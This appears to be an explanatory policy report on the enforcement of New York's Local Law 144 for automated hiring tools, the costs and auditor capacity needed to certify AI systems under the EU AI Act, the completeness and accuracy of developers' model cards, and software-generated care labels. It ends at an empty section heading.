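The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some complaints may never have reached it. When state auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the department. Eight went to the state labor department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect helpline might not have produced many complaints, because a rejected applicant would first have to know that a tool had screened her and that the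 law covered it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also wouldn't commit to fully investigating the potential violations the state had found. Its refusal to study the lack of complaints undermines its claim about compliance, because few complaints are weak evidence of compliance when the reason for them is unknown.

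### What changed in 2026

The department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the FTC. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that the department also has more money, more staff and a new research division. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

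It isn't clear whether this will lead to penalties under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025, and Timko and Schmidt describe such actions as rare. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the Comptroller's review as the New York development that employers should know about. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also concerns hiring tools, but it orders a study of how the tools affect employees.

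The department's powers are also in dispute. Wright and colleagues say that Local Law 144 gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt say that it can act without a complaint. The text allows the city's lawyers to go to court and doesn't require them to wait for a complaint, but it contains no provision for demanding an employer's records. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has subpoena authority. If that extends to Local Law 144, the department could require the supermarket chain to disclose how much weight it gives the model's score.

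### Did audits fail, or did this law?

The law lets employers decide whether it applies to them and relies on complaints for enforcement, which can explain why so few audits were published. Other weaknesses, namely narrow criteria, pooled data and missing demographic information, made many of the published audits uninformative.

The law's design is almost entirely to blame for the shortage of audits. Unlike Gujarat, New York let employers decide whether they were covered, didn't make them send their reports to a regulator, and set no pass mark. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose making employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool. With both changes, a missing audit would usually be a violation, and the city could find it by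 checking the list of registered audits.

The city also chose the narrow criteria. An auditor could report separate ratios for each employer and each kind of job, and could base them on the score an applicant needs to get an interview. A pass mark would be harder to choose. If the city banned every tool with a ratio below 0.80, some employers might go back to human recruiters whose ratio was 0.60, and nobody would know because the law doesn't require audits of recruiters.

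Missing demographic data is the strongest evidence against audits themselves. Applicants can decline to give their race, and a better-written law wouldn't change that. Auditors can publish the range of possible ratios, but for a small group the range may be too wide to be useful. This limits what any bias audit can establish, though it doesn't affect an audit of whether the tool predicts job performance.

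New York's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether a well-enforced audit would reduce discrimination. Wright and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced it so far. Some employers stopped using these tools in the city, but whether their applicants are better off depends on how fairly recruiters choose without them.

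## Why can't every influential system be certified?

Suppose New York closed the gaps in its law, and other governments required a certificate for every influential system, from triage models to credit scores. The work would depend on how many systems there are, how often they change, what each assessment costs, how many people can do assessments, and how many uses one certificate can cover. The most detailed figures come from the European Union. Its AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, a category that overlaps heavily with influential ones.

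### How many systems are there?

Nobody has a reliable count of influential systems. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) cites an estimate that at most 5–15% of AI applications are high-risk, but we can't turn that percentage into a count without knowing how many applications exist.

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues wrote *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) for the Commission while it was preparing the law. Their high-end forecast was that companies in the EU would spend €727 million in 2025 on conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Their assumptions imply an average price of €18,660, so this would pay for roughly 39,000 assessments.

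The forecast assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk and that outsiders would assess all of them. The final law doesn't require outside assessment of every high-risk system, so the forecast is a poor guide to demand under that law, but it is still a useful guess at what certifying everything might involve.

### What does an assessment cost?

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of assessing a system that costs €170,000 to develop. The company would spend 150 hours preparing documents, at a cost of €4,800. It would then pay €18,200 to a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU member state. The notified body would spend about 50 hours reviewing the documents, auditing the data and records, and testing the system. The total would be €23,000, or 13.5% of the development cost. It would fall to €16,800 if the system were part of a product that a notified body already has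 to test.

Companies also need a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for controlling how they design, test and correct their products. Creating one and getting a first product assessed would cost a firm with 100 employees €193,000 to €330,050. Staying compliant would cost another €71,400 a year.

Published cost estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, mostly because they cover different things. The European Commission puts verification at €3,000 to €7,500, the same range that Renda and colleagues gave for reading one product's documents. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, warned that a small or medium-sized firm could face costs of up to €400,000, which is almost exactly Renda and colleagues' upper estimate for a new quality system plus the first year's upkeep. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led their study, called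 Mueller's figure too high. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left quality systems out of their own estimate because they thought most AI companies already had one. The low and high figures could therefore both be about right, depending on whether a company already has a quality system.

The €23,000 is probably too low even for a company with good procedures. It values staff time at €32 an hour, but most experts at a workshop for the study thought AI specialists earn more than that. They also expected testing to cost more because there were no common procedures for it. The study left out legal fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour and the sales a company loses while it waits for approval. Most of the AI Act had not taken effect when the Commission reviewed the costs in November 2025, so there wasn't enough experience to settle the question.

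American estimates are higher. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Audits of frontier developers cost that much or more. METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits alone.

### Who could do the work?

Nobody seems to have counted the people qualified to audit machine-learning systems, but there are signs of a shortage. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an Illinois law that requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist.

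In Europe, only notified bodies may carry out the AI Act's outside assessments. A national authority must verify each one and report it to the Commission and the other member states, according to *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) says that notified bodies must be independent and employ people with the relevant expertise, and that accreditation is the preferred way to demonstrate competence. The testing company DEKRA announced in March 2026 that it was the first laboratory accredited under the Act. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* says the accreditation covers biometric systems, such as those that classify people by physical traits. Accreditation supports a laboratory's application to become a notified body but does not grant that status.

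The law had then been in force for 19 months. Many member states had missed an August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that run the system. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that delays in some states were holding up the assessors of medical devices. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) listed late assessment frameworks and missing standards among the reasons compliance had been harder than expected. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

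Designating more organisations won't be enough if they can't test software. Experts told Renda and colleagues that notified bodies for medical devices rarely, if ever, tested products containing software. The bodies lacked the expertise, couldn't test software exhaustively, and worried about their legal position if they missed a harmful defect. Instead, they reviewed the company's quality system and documents, which shows little about how well the product works.

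### How many auditors would be enough?

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 influential systems, a first assessment takes 20 auditor-days, and developers update each system four times a year. If checking an update takes five auditor-days, each system needs 20 + 4 × 5 = 40 auditor-days in the first year. Certifying all of them would take 400,000 auditor-days, or 2,000 full-time auditors who each work 200 days a year.

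| Assumption changed | Auditor-days in the first year | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| 20,000 systems instead of 10,000 | 800,000 | 4,000 |
| First assessment takes 40 days instead of 20 | 600,000 | 3,000 |
| 12 updates a year instead of four | 800,000 | 4,000 |
| Every update needs a full 20-day assessment | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| 12 updates a year, each needing a full assessment | 2,600,000 | 13,000 |
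| Each system has three uses that need separate certificates | 1,200,000 | 6,000 |

The total workload depends most on the number of systems. Doubling that number doubles the work, whereas doubling the length of the first assessment increases it by only half. But a legislature can limit the number of systems by defining "influential" narrowly, while developers decide when to update them. Updates also make up a growing share of the work. If no new systems appeared, checking updates would take up all of the second year's 200,000 auditor-days, and after three years it would account for three-quarters of the total.

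Renda and colleagues' figures lead to a smaller but comparable estimate. At 50 hours each, 39,000 assessments would occupy about 1,200 people for a year if nobody updated their systems. A large economy could train a few thousand auditors, but it would be much harder to justify training 13,000 just to keep certificates valid for the same 10,000 systems.

### Why an update or a new population can void a certificate

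Replacing one part of a conventionally engineered product often leaves the rest unchanged, but retraining a model may change all of its internal numbers at once. The new version can therefore get worse on cases the developer never meant to affect.

Suppose a hospital's triage model is certified as missing fewer than 1% of urgent patients. The vendor then updates it, and a second hospital that treats many more children buys the new version.

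| | Misses among adults | Misses among children | Children's share of urgent patients | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified version, first hospital | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.50% |
| Updated version, first hospital | 0.3% | 3% | 5% | 0.44% |
| Updated version, second hospital | 0.3% | 3% | 40% | 1.38% |

At the first hospital, the update improves the overall rate but makes the model six times worse for children. A certifier who checked only the overall rate would renew the certificate. At the second hospital, the same version fails the standard with no change to the code, because far more of the urgent patients there are children.

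Jacobs and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This rule would catch many large updates, but it is less suited to a gradual change in the population, which involves no modification to the system.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking what changes quickly more often than what changes slowly. Auditors would examine a company's governance in depth periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor fast-changing features continuously. This should take much less work than repeating the whole audit.

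### Hiring and medicine may need separate certificates

Renda and colleagues conclude that the risks of AI depend heavily on context and specific use. The most obvious case is a general-purpose model that developers build into different products.

Suppose a language model leaves out one fact in every 200 when it summarises documents. A recruiter uses it for job applications, and a hospital uses it for patients' notes that go to the triage nurse. In hiring, the omissions may do little harm if they are mostly hobbies, but they could be discriminatory if the model tends to drop women's qualifications. In the hospital, leaving out a single allergy could kill someone. The error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is good enough for either job.

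The two certifiers would need different test cases, pass marks and experts, because someone who can tell whether a qualification matters for a warehouse job probably can't tell whether a symptom is urgent. It also matters who reads the summaries, since a nurse who can ask the patient about allergies may catch the kind of omission that a recruiter with 500 applications would never notice. European law also requires different assessment procedures for hiring software and medical devices.

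Some of the evidence can serve both purposes. If one certifier has confirmed that outsiders can't tamper with the model, the other doesn't have to repeat the work if both products run the same version in the same way. But the more a developer adapts the model to one use, the less the shared evidence covers. If a buyer retrains a system on its own data, Renda and colleagues expect a notified body to audit both the original developer's data and the buyer's.

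### The burden on small developers

Much of the cost of certification doesn't depend on a company's size. Renda and colleagues assumed that about half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality system was fixed and the rest rose with staff numbers. A company with 100 employees and no existing system would pay €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year, or about €2,600 to €4,000 per employee. With 50 employees, it would pay €216,000 to €319,000. Extrapolating linearly to a company with ten employees gives roughly €177,000 to €253,000, or €18,000 to €25,000 per employee.

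Costs like these could keep new companies out of the market. Some of Renda and colleagues' interviewees said they might avoid making regulated systems. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if most companies already had quality systems, as the Commission assumed, the law would favour those incumbents over new businesses. This seems right, though it doesn't show that the requirement is a mistake, since a start-up that can't afford to test its triage model perhaps shouldn't sell it. But the cost could also exclude a start-up that has a better model and tests it carefully but can't afford the paperwork.

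According to *AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, the Commission concluded that most small and medium-sized firms would be unaffected because only high-risk applications carry these obligations. But a small company whose only product is a hiring model would still have to meet them.

Participants in the study's workshop suggested letting small firms share the cost of quality systems, or subsidising their tests, as Singapore does. In 2026 the EU extended some of the Act's help for small firms to somewhat larger ones. Subsidies are probably better than exemptions, because a wrongly rejected applicant loses just as much when the vendor is small.

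### Could certification become cheaper?

The Certification Working Group told NTIA that audits cost little compared with developing a system and with the technology's effects. This is true for expensive systems, since even €330,050 is only about 3% of the cost of a €10 million system. But for a company whose sole product cost €170,000, the yearly upkeep of €71,400 is 42% of the product's cost. Audits will also become more expensive relative to development if software becomes cheaper to build. If the €170,000 system could be had for €17,000, a €23,000 assessment would cost more than the system.

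It may be fairer to compare the cost with the number of people affected. A €23,000 assessment of a hiring model costs 23 cents per applicant if the model ranks 100,000 people, and €46 if it ranks 500. Certification therefore costs less per person for widely used systems than for specialised ones, whoever develops them.

Certifying shared components once would save some work. Renda and colleagues thought it would be cheapest for a component's developer and its buyer to certify their own parts separately. But they doubted that a component's certificate would help the buyer much, because advanced products usually need additional data to suit their purpose. In the invented example, if shared evidence cut each first assessment from 20 days to 12, the total would fall to 320,000 auditor-days, or 1,600 auditors. However, an update to a popular component could require checks on thousands of products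 at once.

The supply of auditors should grow if demand is steady. Renda and colleagues expected a rush of early applications and a lack of competition to raise prices at first, and experience to lower costs later. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit auditors and assign them to audits, with voluntary industry fees helping new firms enter the market. But even if a country started with 200 qualified auditors and doubled the number every two years, it would take almost seven years to reach 2,000. If the number of systems doubled at the same rate, there would be no more auditors per system than at the start. Brundage and colleagues want the field to grow fast without losing quality, which is hard because clients want to hire the same experienced auditors who would train newcomers.

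Automation is the most promising way to keep up with updates. Notified bodies and manufacturers of healthcare products already use AI in assessments, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*. If software cut the time for checking an update from five days to one, the invented example would need 1,200 auditors instead of 2,000. Automation would save the most time on measurements like the hiring model's selection ratio, which software can recompute from existing records. It would save less on the triage model, because doctors would still have to decide which of the new test patients were urgent.

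### Which limits will last?

The shortage of notified bodies is temporary, and so are the high prices caused by unfamiliar rules and a lack of competition. Some of the shortage of skilled auditors is temporary too, though it could last most of a decade.

Other limits will remain no matter how many auditors there are. Testing a model on one group of patients will never establish how it performs on a very different group, and testing it for hiring won't show that it is safe in a hospital. Developers will keep updating their systems, often for good reasons such as fixing a fault that an auditor found. Better tools can make the checks cheaper, but someone will still have to supply new cases with correct answers. Some fixed cost will also remain, which will be hard to justify for a system that affects few people or does little harm when it fails.

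Certifying every influential system is therefore possible in principle, but it would be a poor use of auditors for a long time. In the invented example, a country with 500 auditors could certify 2,500 of the 10,000 systems and keep up with their updates in the first year. It would do best to choose the systems whose failures would be most harmful and hardest to reverse. For the other 7,500, it would have to rely mainly on developers' self-reports.

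## What do developers report about their own systems, and how accurate is it?

Developers usually describe how a model works, and many publish a test score. They are much less likely to say whom the model might harm, when not to use it, or what data they tested it on. Without the test data, nobody can properly check the score. As a result, researchers know a good deal about how complete self-reports are but little about how accurate they are.

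### What the formats ask for

Three proposals from 2018 shaped most of today's formats. Large AI companies later added system cards, which they publish alongside their main models.

| Format | What it describes | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, maintenance |
| FactSheet | A complete AI service, which may contain several models | Purpose, performance, safety, security, lineage (the history of the data and versions behind the service) |
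| Model card | One trained model | Model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results by group, ethical considerations, caveats |
| System card | A large company's model as released, with its safeguards | No standard list; usually abilities, tests for dangerous behaviour, and safeguards |

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed the first of these. *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints its questions, which include who funded the dataset, how much its collectors earned, and whether it contains every possible case or only a sample. An honest answer to the last question would have shown that the hiring vendor's file covered only shop jobs.

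IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed describing the whole service, because safe components can add up to an unsafe system. Arnold and colleagues borrowed the idea of a FactSheet from manufacturers' own declarations that their products meet a standard. Under their proposal, a supplier could add test results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and would have to issue a new version whenever it changed the service.

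Model cards became the most widely used of the three. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document that reports a model's results by group and by combinations of groups. The paper explains the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges noted that the company had hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A model card with one result for women and another for Black applicants could hide the same problem.

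Mitchell and colleagues also filled in two cards as examples. One covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled people as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and some users discovered this. The fifth version did better, but the developers might have caught the fault before their users did if they had published results for each of these words at launch.

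The template requires only basic details about training data, such as how many people from each group it includes, because the data may be confidential. The toxicity card describes its training data as proprietary but names some of the websites the comments came from.

### A good and a poor entry

Suppose the hiring vendor has to fill in the field for results by group. Here are two entries it could write about the same model.

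| | Entry |
|---|---|
| Poor | "We tested the model extensively on real applications. It treats men and women fairly, with a ratio of 0.90. Results may vary." |
| Good | "We ran version 3.2 on all 4,000 applications that one supermarket chain received last year. For shop jobs, it selected 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women (ratio 0.90, 95% interval 0.78 to 1.03). For warehouse jobs, it selected 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women (ratio 0.57, interval 0.48 to 0.67). We don't know the reason for the gap. We had no data on race, age or disability." |

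The 0.90 in the poor entry is a real result, but a buyer would wrongly assume it covers warehouse jobs. With the good entry, the buyer could use the model for shop jobs only, and anyone with the application file could recompute the numbers.

The intervals show how much each ratio could vary by chance with a different group of similar applicants. Mitchell and colleagues ask for them where possible. The interval for shop jobs extends slightly below the standard of 0.80, so even the vendor's favourable result doesn't firmly establish that the model meets it.

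The good entry takes only a little more work, but the vendor could lose a sale because a competitor with an equally biased model and a vaguer card might look safer.

### How complete are the reports?

Most studies of self-reports use Hugging Face, where a model's card appears on the same page as the model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that only 42.8% of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 had a card, but that those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

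In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models (models that anyone can download and run) as of 11 January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a model card and 85.0% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable uses.

It is much harder to say how many cards contain useful information about risks, because the answer depends heavily on how researchers look for it. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related keywords. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) had four people read the cards of 500 sentiment-analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and look for 39 items in each card. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to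 compile AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of a model's parts, such as its datasets and licence.

| Study | Models | Method | Share with information on risks or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open models | Keyword search | 75.2% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded sentiment models | Four human readers | About 4% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads | Software that extracts fields | 16.7% for technical limitations, 9.8% for safety risks |

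The samples differ, but the methods probably explain much of the range. A card can pass a keyword search with a single stock phrase. Chae and colleagues complain about disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", which developers write without describing any test or observed failure. The 75.2% is therefore better read as the share of developers who mention safety than as the share who explain it.

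Kadasi and colleagues' readers found large gaps in the cards' other fields too. About 68% of the cards contained nothing about the training data, and 99% didn't identify any unsuitable uses. For 23% of the models, the outputs had names like "label 0" and "label 1", and the developer hadn't explained which one meant "negative".

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives a more favourable picture. Roughly 60% of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined listed unsuitable uses, compared with 1% in the sentiment study. The 100 cards covered many types of model, whereas most of the 500 sentiment models had hardly any users. But developers still wrote more about technical matters. Over 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, test measures and computing needs, while only about 20% covered how to interpret its decisions.

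*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face. All ten discussed the quality of the data, training or results, but only six contained a risk assessment. The original model card template may have contributed to these omissions. Puhlfürß and colleagues point out that it put ethical considerations near the end and left them vague.

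The completeness scores for the bills of materials can be misleading. The average was 54.31 out of 100, but 20 of those points were for format fields, such as the file's serial number, which every file had. The model-card information was only 19.51% complete. Almost every file had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text.

The software also found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. That is hard to believe, since Kadasi and colleagues' readers found at least some information on direct use in about 15% of their cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the software extracts information may affect which fields appear, so the zero is probably due more to a limit of the software than to every developer leaving the statement out.

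For large companies, the best evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which awarded 13 companies points for 100 kinds of disclosure, from sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release.

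The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition made several criteria stricter and added four companies, two of which tied for last place. Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, received no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

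### Are the reported scores accurate?

Completeness and accuracy are separate, because a developer can fill in every field with false information or publish a single correct number. Kadasi and colleagues tried to measure accuracy by retesting their 500 sentiment models. They compared results using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a category or wrongly includes others.

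About 60% of the model cards reported no score. Of the models with a reported score, about 88% scored lower in the new test. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 new Reddit comments, where the average F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.74 in the cards.

Kadasi and colleagues' test can't establish their conclusion that 88% of developers overstated their models' performance. Developers rarely identified the data behind the scores in their model cards, so the researchers tested the models on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news instead. A developer could have honestly measured 0.74 on film reviews for a model that scores 0.41 on political arguments.

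Some of the comparisons were also unfair. The 500 included models for German and Arabic text, while the people who labelled the Reddit comments were students proficient in English. The students often disagreed about the right answers, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so even an excellent model would have lost points.

The results do show that a score in a card is a poor guide to how the model will perform on other data. For a buyer, this can be almost as harmful as a false score, because the supermarket chain needs to know how the model performs on its own applicants, not on the vendor's test file. But a vendor that invented a score should face consequences, while one that reported a real result on unusual data should have to describe the data.

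Researchers would need to rerun the same version of each model on the same data, with the same measure and settings, to find out how often developers report false scores. Few cards contain enough information for this. The large companies do only somewhat better. Wan and colleagues found that they usually publish tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

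A score can also mislead even if outsiders can reproduce it exactly. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them were in the model's training data. The model answers those 300 correctly from memory and gets 60% of the other 700 right, which is 420. Anyone who reruns the test will get the same score of 72%, but the model would score about 60% on new questions. Readers could allow for this if developers disclosed the overlap, but none of the 13 companies in the index adequately did so.

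Kadasi and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how much information a model's card contained and how well the model performed, so a buyer cannot assume that a well-documented model is a good one. The statistically significant correlations were between 0.15 and 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.23, differences in documentation would account for about 5% of the variation in the models' performance rankings.

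Documentation was much more strongly correlated with downloads, at about 0.6. This may be because users prefer well-documented models, or because developers put more effort into documenting models that people use. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related keywords, but all the models they studied were already popular. The sentiment models ranged from heavily used to nearly unused, which makes a relationship easier to detect.

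### Which failures can a reader detect?

When developers report on their own systems, they can leave things out, write vaguely, choose tests that favour the system, or make false statements. A careful reader will notice some of these problems but can't detect others without access to the model or its data.

| Failure | What the hiring vendor might do | Can a reader detect it from the report? |
|---|---|---|
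| Omission | Leave out the warehouse jobs | Yes, if the template has a field for every kind of job; otherwise only if the reader knows that the model also ranks warehouse applicants |
| Vagueness | Write that "the model may show some bias" | Yes |
| Favourable choice of tests | Report only the month with the best ratio | Sometimes, if the vendor describes the data and settings |
| False statement | Write 0.90 after calculating 0.57 | Rarely |

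Vagueness is the easiest problem to detect, because a reader can ask whether any possible result would contradict the statement. No result could contradict "may show some bias", which fits a ratio of 0.98 as well as one of 0.30.

Developers can mislead people badly by choosing favourable tests, even if every number they publish is correct. Suppose the hiring model selects 30% of men and 22.5% of women in the long run, a ratio of 0.75, and 100 men and 100 women apply each month. There is about an 80% chance that in at least one month of the year it will select at least as many women as men. The vendor could then truthfully report a ratio of 1.00 or better for that month. A reader might wonder why the test covered only one month, but couldn't see the other 11 results.

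Companies can also choose which kinds of test to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of the most capable models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as fairness. Arnold and colleagues wanted a standard, rather than suppliers, to set the measures and test conditions. Many choices that favour the supplier would then become omissions, which are easier to notice. For example, if the standard required a ratio for each month, the vendor would have to leave 11 fields blank.

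Readers usually cannot tell from the card alone that a statement is false. If the model is open, a reader can download it and repeat the test, provided that the developer identified the data. To check the hiring model, a reader would need both the vendor's software and the application file. The most useful requirement for a self-report may therefore be that it name the model version, the test data, the measure and the settings, because a developer that leaves these out is fairly unlikely to be caught making a false statement.

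Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that any template could soon prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental, and recommended using cards alongside other tools, including third-party audits. Penalties for false reports could also help, but only if someone sometimes checks the reports.

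### What self-reports are good for

Despite these problems, self-reports have advantages over relying on outside checks alone. They are cheap, can draw on knowledge only the developer has, and leave a record of what the developer claimed.

In the European cost estimate, the company's own documents made up only about a fifth of an assessment's cost, so a self-report based on similar documents would be much cheaper. Arnold and colleagues warned that filling in a FactSheet can be laborious, though they expected software to supply most of the information eventually.

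Developers also know things that are hard to discover from outside. An auditor with the finished hiring model could measure its selection ratios, but might never learn that the vendor had abandoned an earlier version because it rejected too many older applicants. Even a vendor's statement that it had no data on disability is useful, because it shows an auditor where to look first.

Finally, other people can enforce a specific claim. Arnold and colleagues suggested that FactSheets could form the basis of service agreements, and Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek remedies. The supermarket chain could put the vendor's figures into its contract and require a ratio of at least 0.80 for every kind of job. It should also keep a dated copy of the report in case the vendor later changes or withdraws it.

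Arnold and colleagues expected competition to encourage voluntary reporting, because customers would prefer suppliers that were open about their products. The evidence is mixed. Among the most popular open models, those with more safety information don't get more downloads. But the three highest-scoring companies in the transparency index all sell mainly to businesses. The four business-focused companies scored about five times as many points on average as the other nine for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models.

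Four companies are too few to prove that business customers caused the difference, and IBM, which proposed FactSheets, may just care more about documentation. Still, customers who sign large contracts plausibly get answers that the public doesn't. The supermarket chain could refuse to buy the hiring model until the vendor had completed every field. A rejected applicant has no such leverage, so only a law can make the vendor answer unless the chain asks on her behalf.

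## What can software measure or write in the developer's place?

Developers leave parts of a model card blank partly because filling them in is slow and unrewarding, and software can now do much of this work. Some tools measure the model, some draft its documentation, and others score existing documentation. A measured running time is very different evidence from a drafted paragraph on ethics or a score for completeness, though a vendor could call any of these an automated report.

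### Care labels

Most people who own a washing machine don't want to study how it works. Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Yes we care!*, have the same kind of user in mind for machine learning. They propose a care label, a short summary of a method's properties modelled on the tags in clothes. Their software produces it in four steps:

1. It looks up the method in a database of theoretical properties. Experts answer yes-or-no questions about each method, such as whether its results are exact. They then rate it from A (best) to D for expressivity, usability, reliability, running time and memory.
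2. If the user combines several components, the combination normally gets the worst rating of any component.
3. It tests whether the actual program behaves as the theory predicts. For reliability, it runs the program on artificial data with known answers. For time and memory, it runs the program on larger and larger inputs and checks how fast the costs grow.
4. It measures the time, memory and energy that the program uses on a medium-sized data set.

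The third step is necessary because a sound method can have a faulty or badly written program.

Morik and colleagues try this out on Markov random fields, which model how many uncertain quantities depend on one another. One use is filling the gaps that clouds leave in satellite images, where a missing pixel probably resembles its neighbours. The probability of any combination of values x is:

P(x) = (1/Z) × ∏ ψ_C(x_C)

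Each ψ_C scores how well the values in one group C of linked quantities fit together, and the formula multiplies these scores. Z is the sum of this product over every possible combination of values, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a 14-by-14 grid of squares that are each on or off, Z has 2¹⁹⁶ terms, or about 10⁵⁹, so no computer can add them one by one.

The junction-tree algorithm groups the squares into overlapping clusters and gets the exact answer without listing every combination, but its time and memory grow exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. Loopy belief propagation repeatedly updates the estimate for each square from the estimates for its neighbours. This is fast, but when the connections form loops, a square's own estimate can come back to it as if it were new evidence. The answers may then be wrong, and in general no formula limits the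 error.

| | Junction tree | Loopy belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | A | A |
| Usability | B | C |
| Reliability | A | D |
| Running time, in theory | D | B |
| Memory, in theory | D | B |
| Reliability tests | Passed | Failed on most data sets |
| Time and memory tests | Passed | Passed |
| Measured time | 9.86 seconds | 0.0006 seconds |
| Measured memory | 157 MB | 77 MB |
| Measured energy | 417 watt-seconds | 0.02 watt-seconds |

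The exact method took about 16,000 times as long and used about 20,000 times as much energy. Someone who has never heard of either algorithm could use the label to decide whether exact answers are worth the extra time and energy. The junction tree passed its time test because it slowed down as much as the theory predicts, so a pass doesn't mean that an algorithm is fast.

The letter grades are more subjective than the measurements, because ten experts set them by majority vote, with ties going in the method's favour. The label also leaves out accuracy, because accuracy depends on the data and no method does best on every problem. That is a good reason, but a care label for the hiring vendor's method would therefore contain nothing about which applicants it selects.

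Neural networks are harder to label because the theory does little to distinguish one type from another. *The Care Label Concept* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021) therefore labels particular trained models, each tested on a particular data set. These labels include accuracy, but they grade four image classifiers against each other. MobileNetV3 got an A for its accuracy of 74.0% and a D for the energy used to train it. By the same rule, ResNet-18 gets a B for 69.8% and VGG11 a C for 69.0%, although they are less than a percentage point apart. Adding a fifth model to the comparison could also change a model's grade.

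### Is a label from software a certificate?

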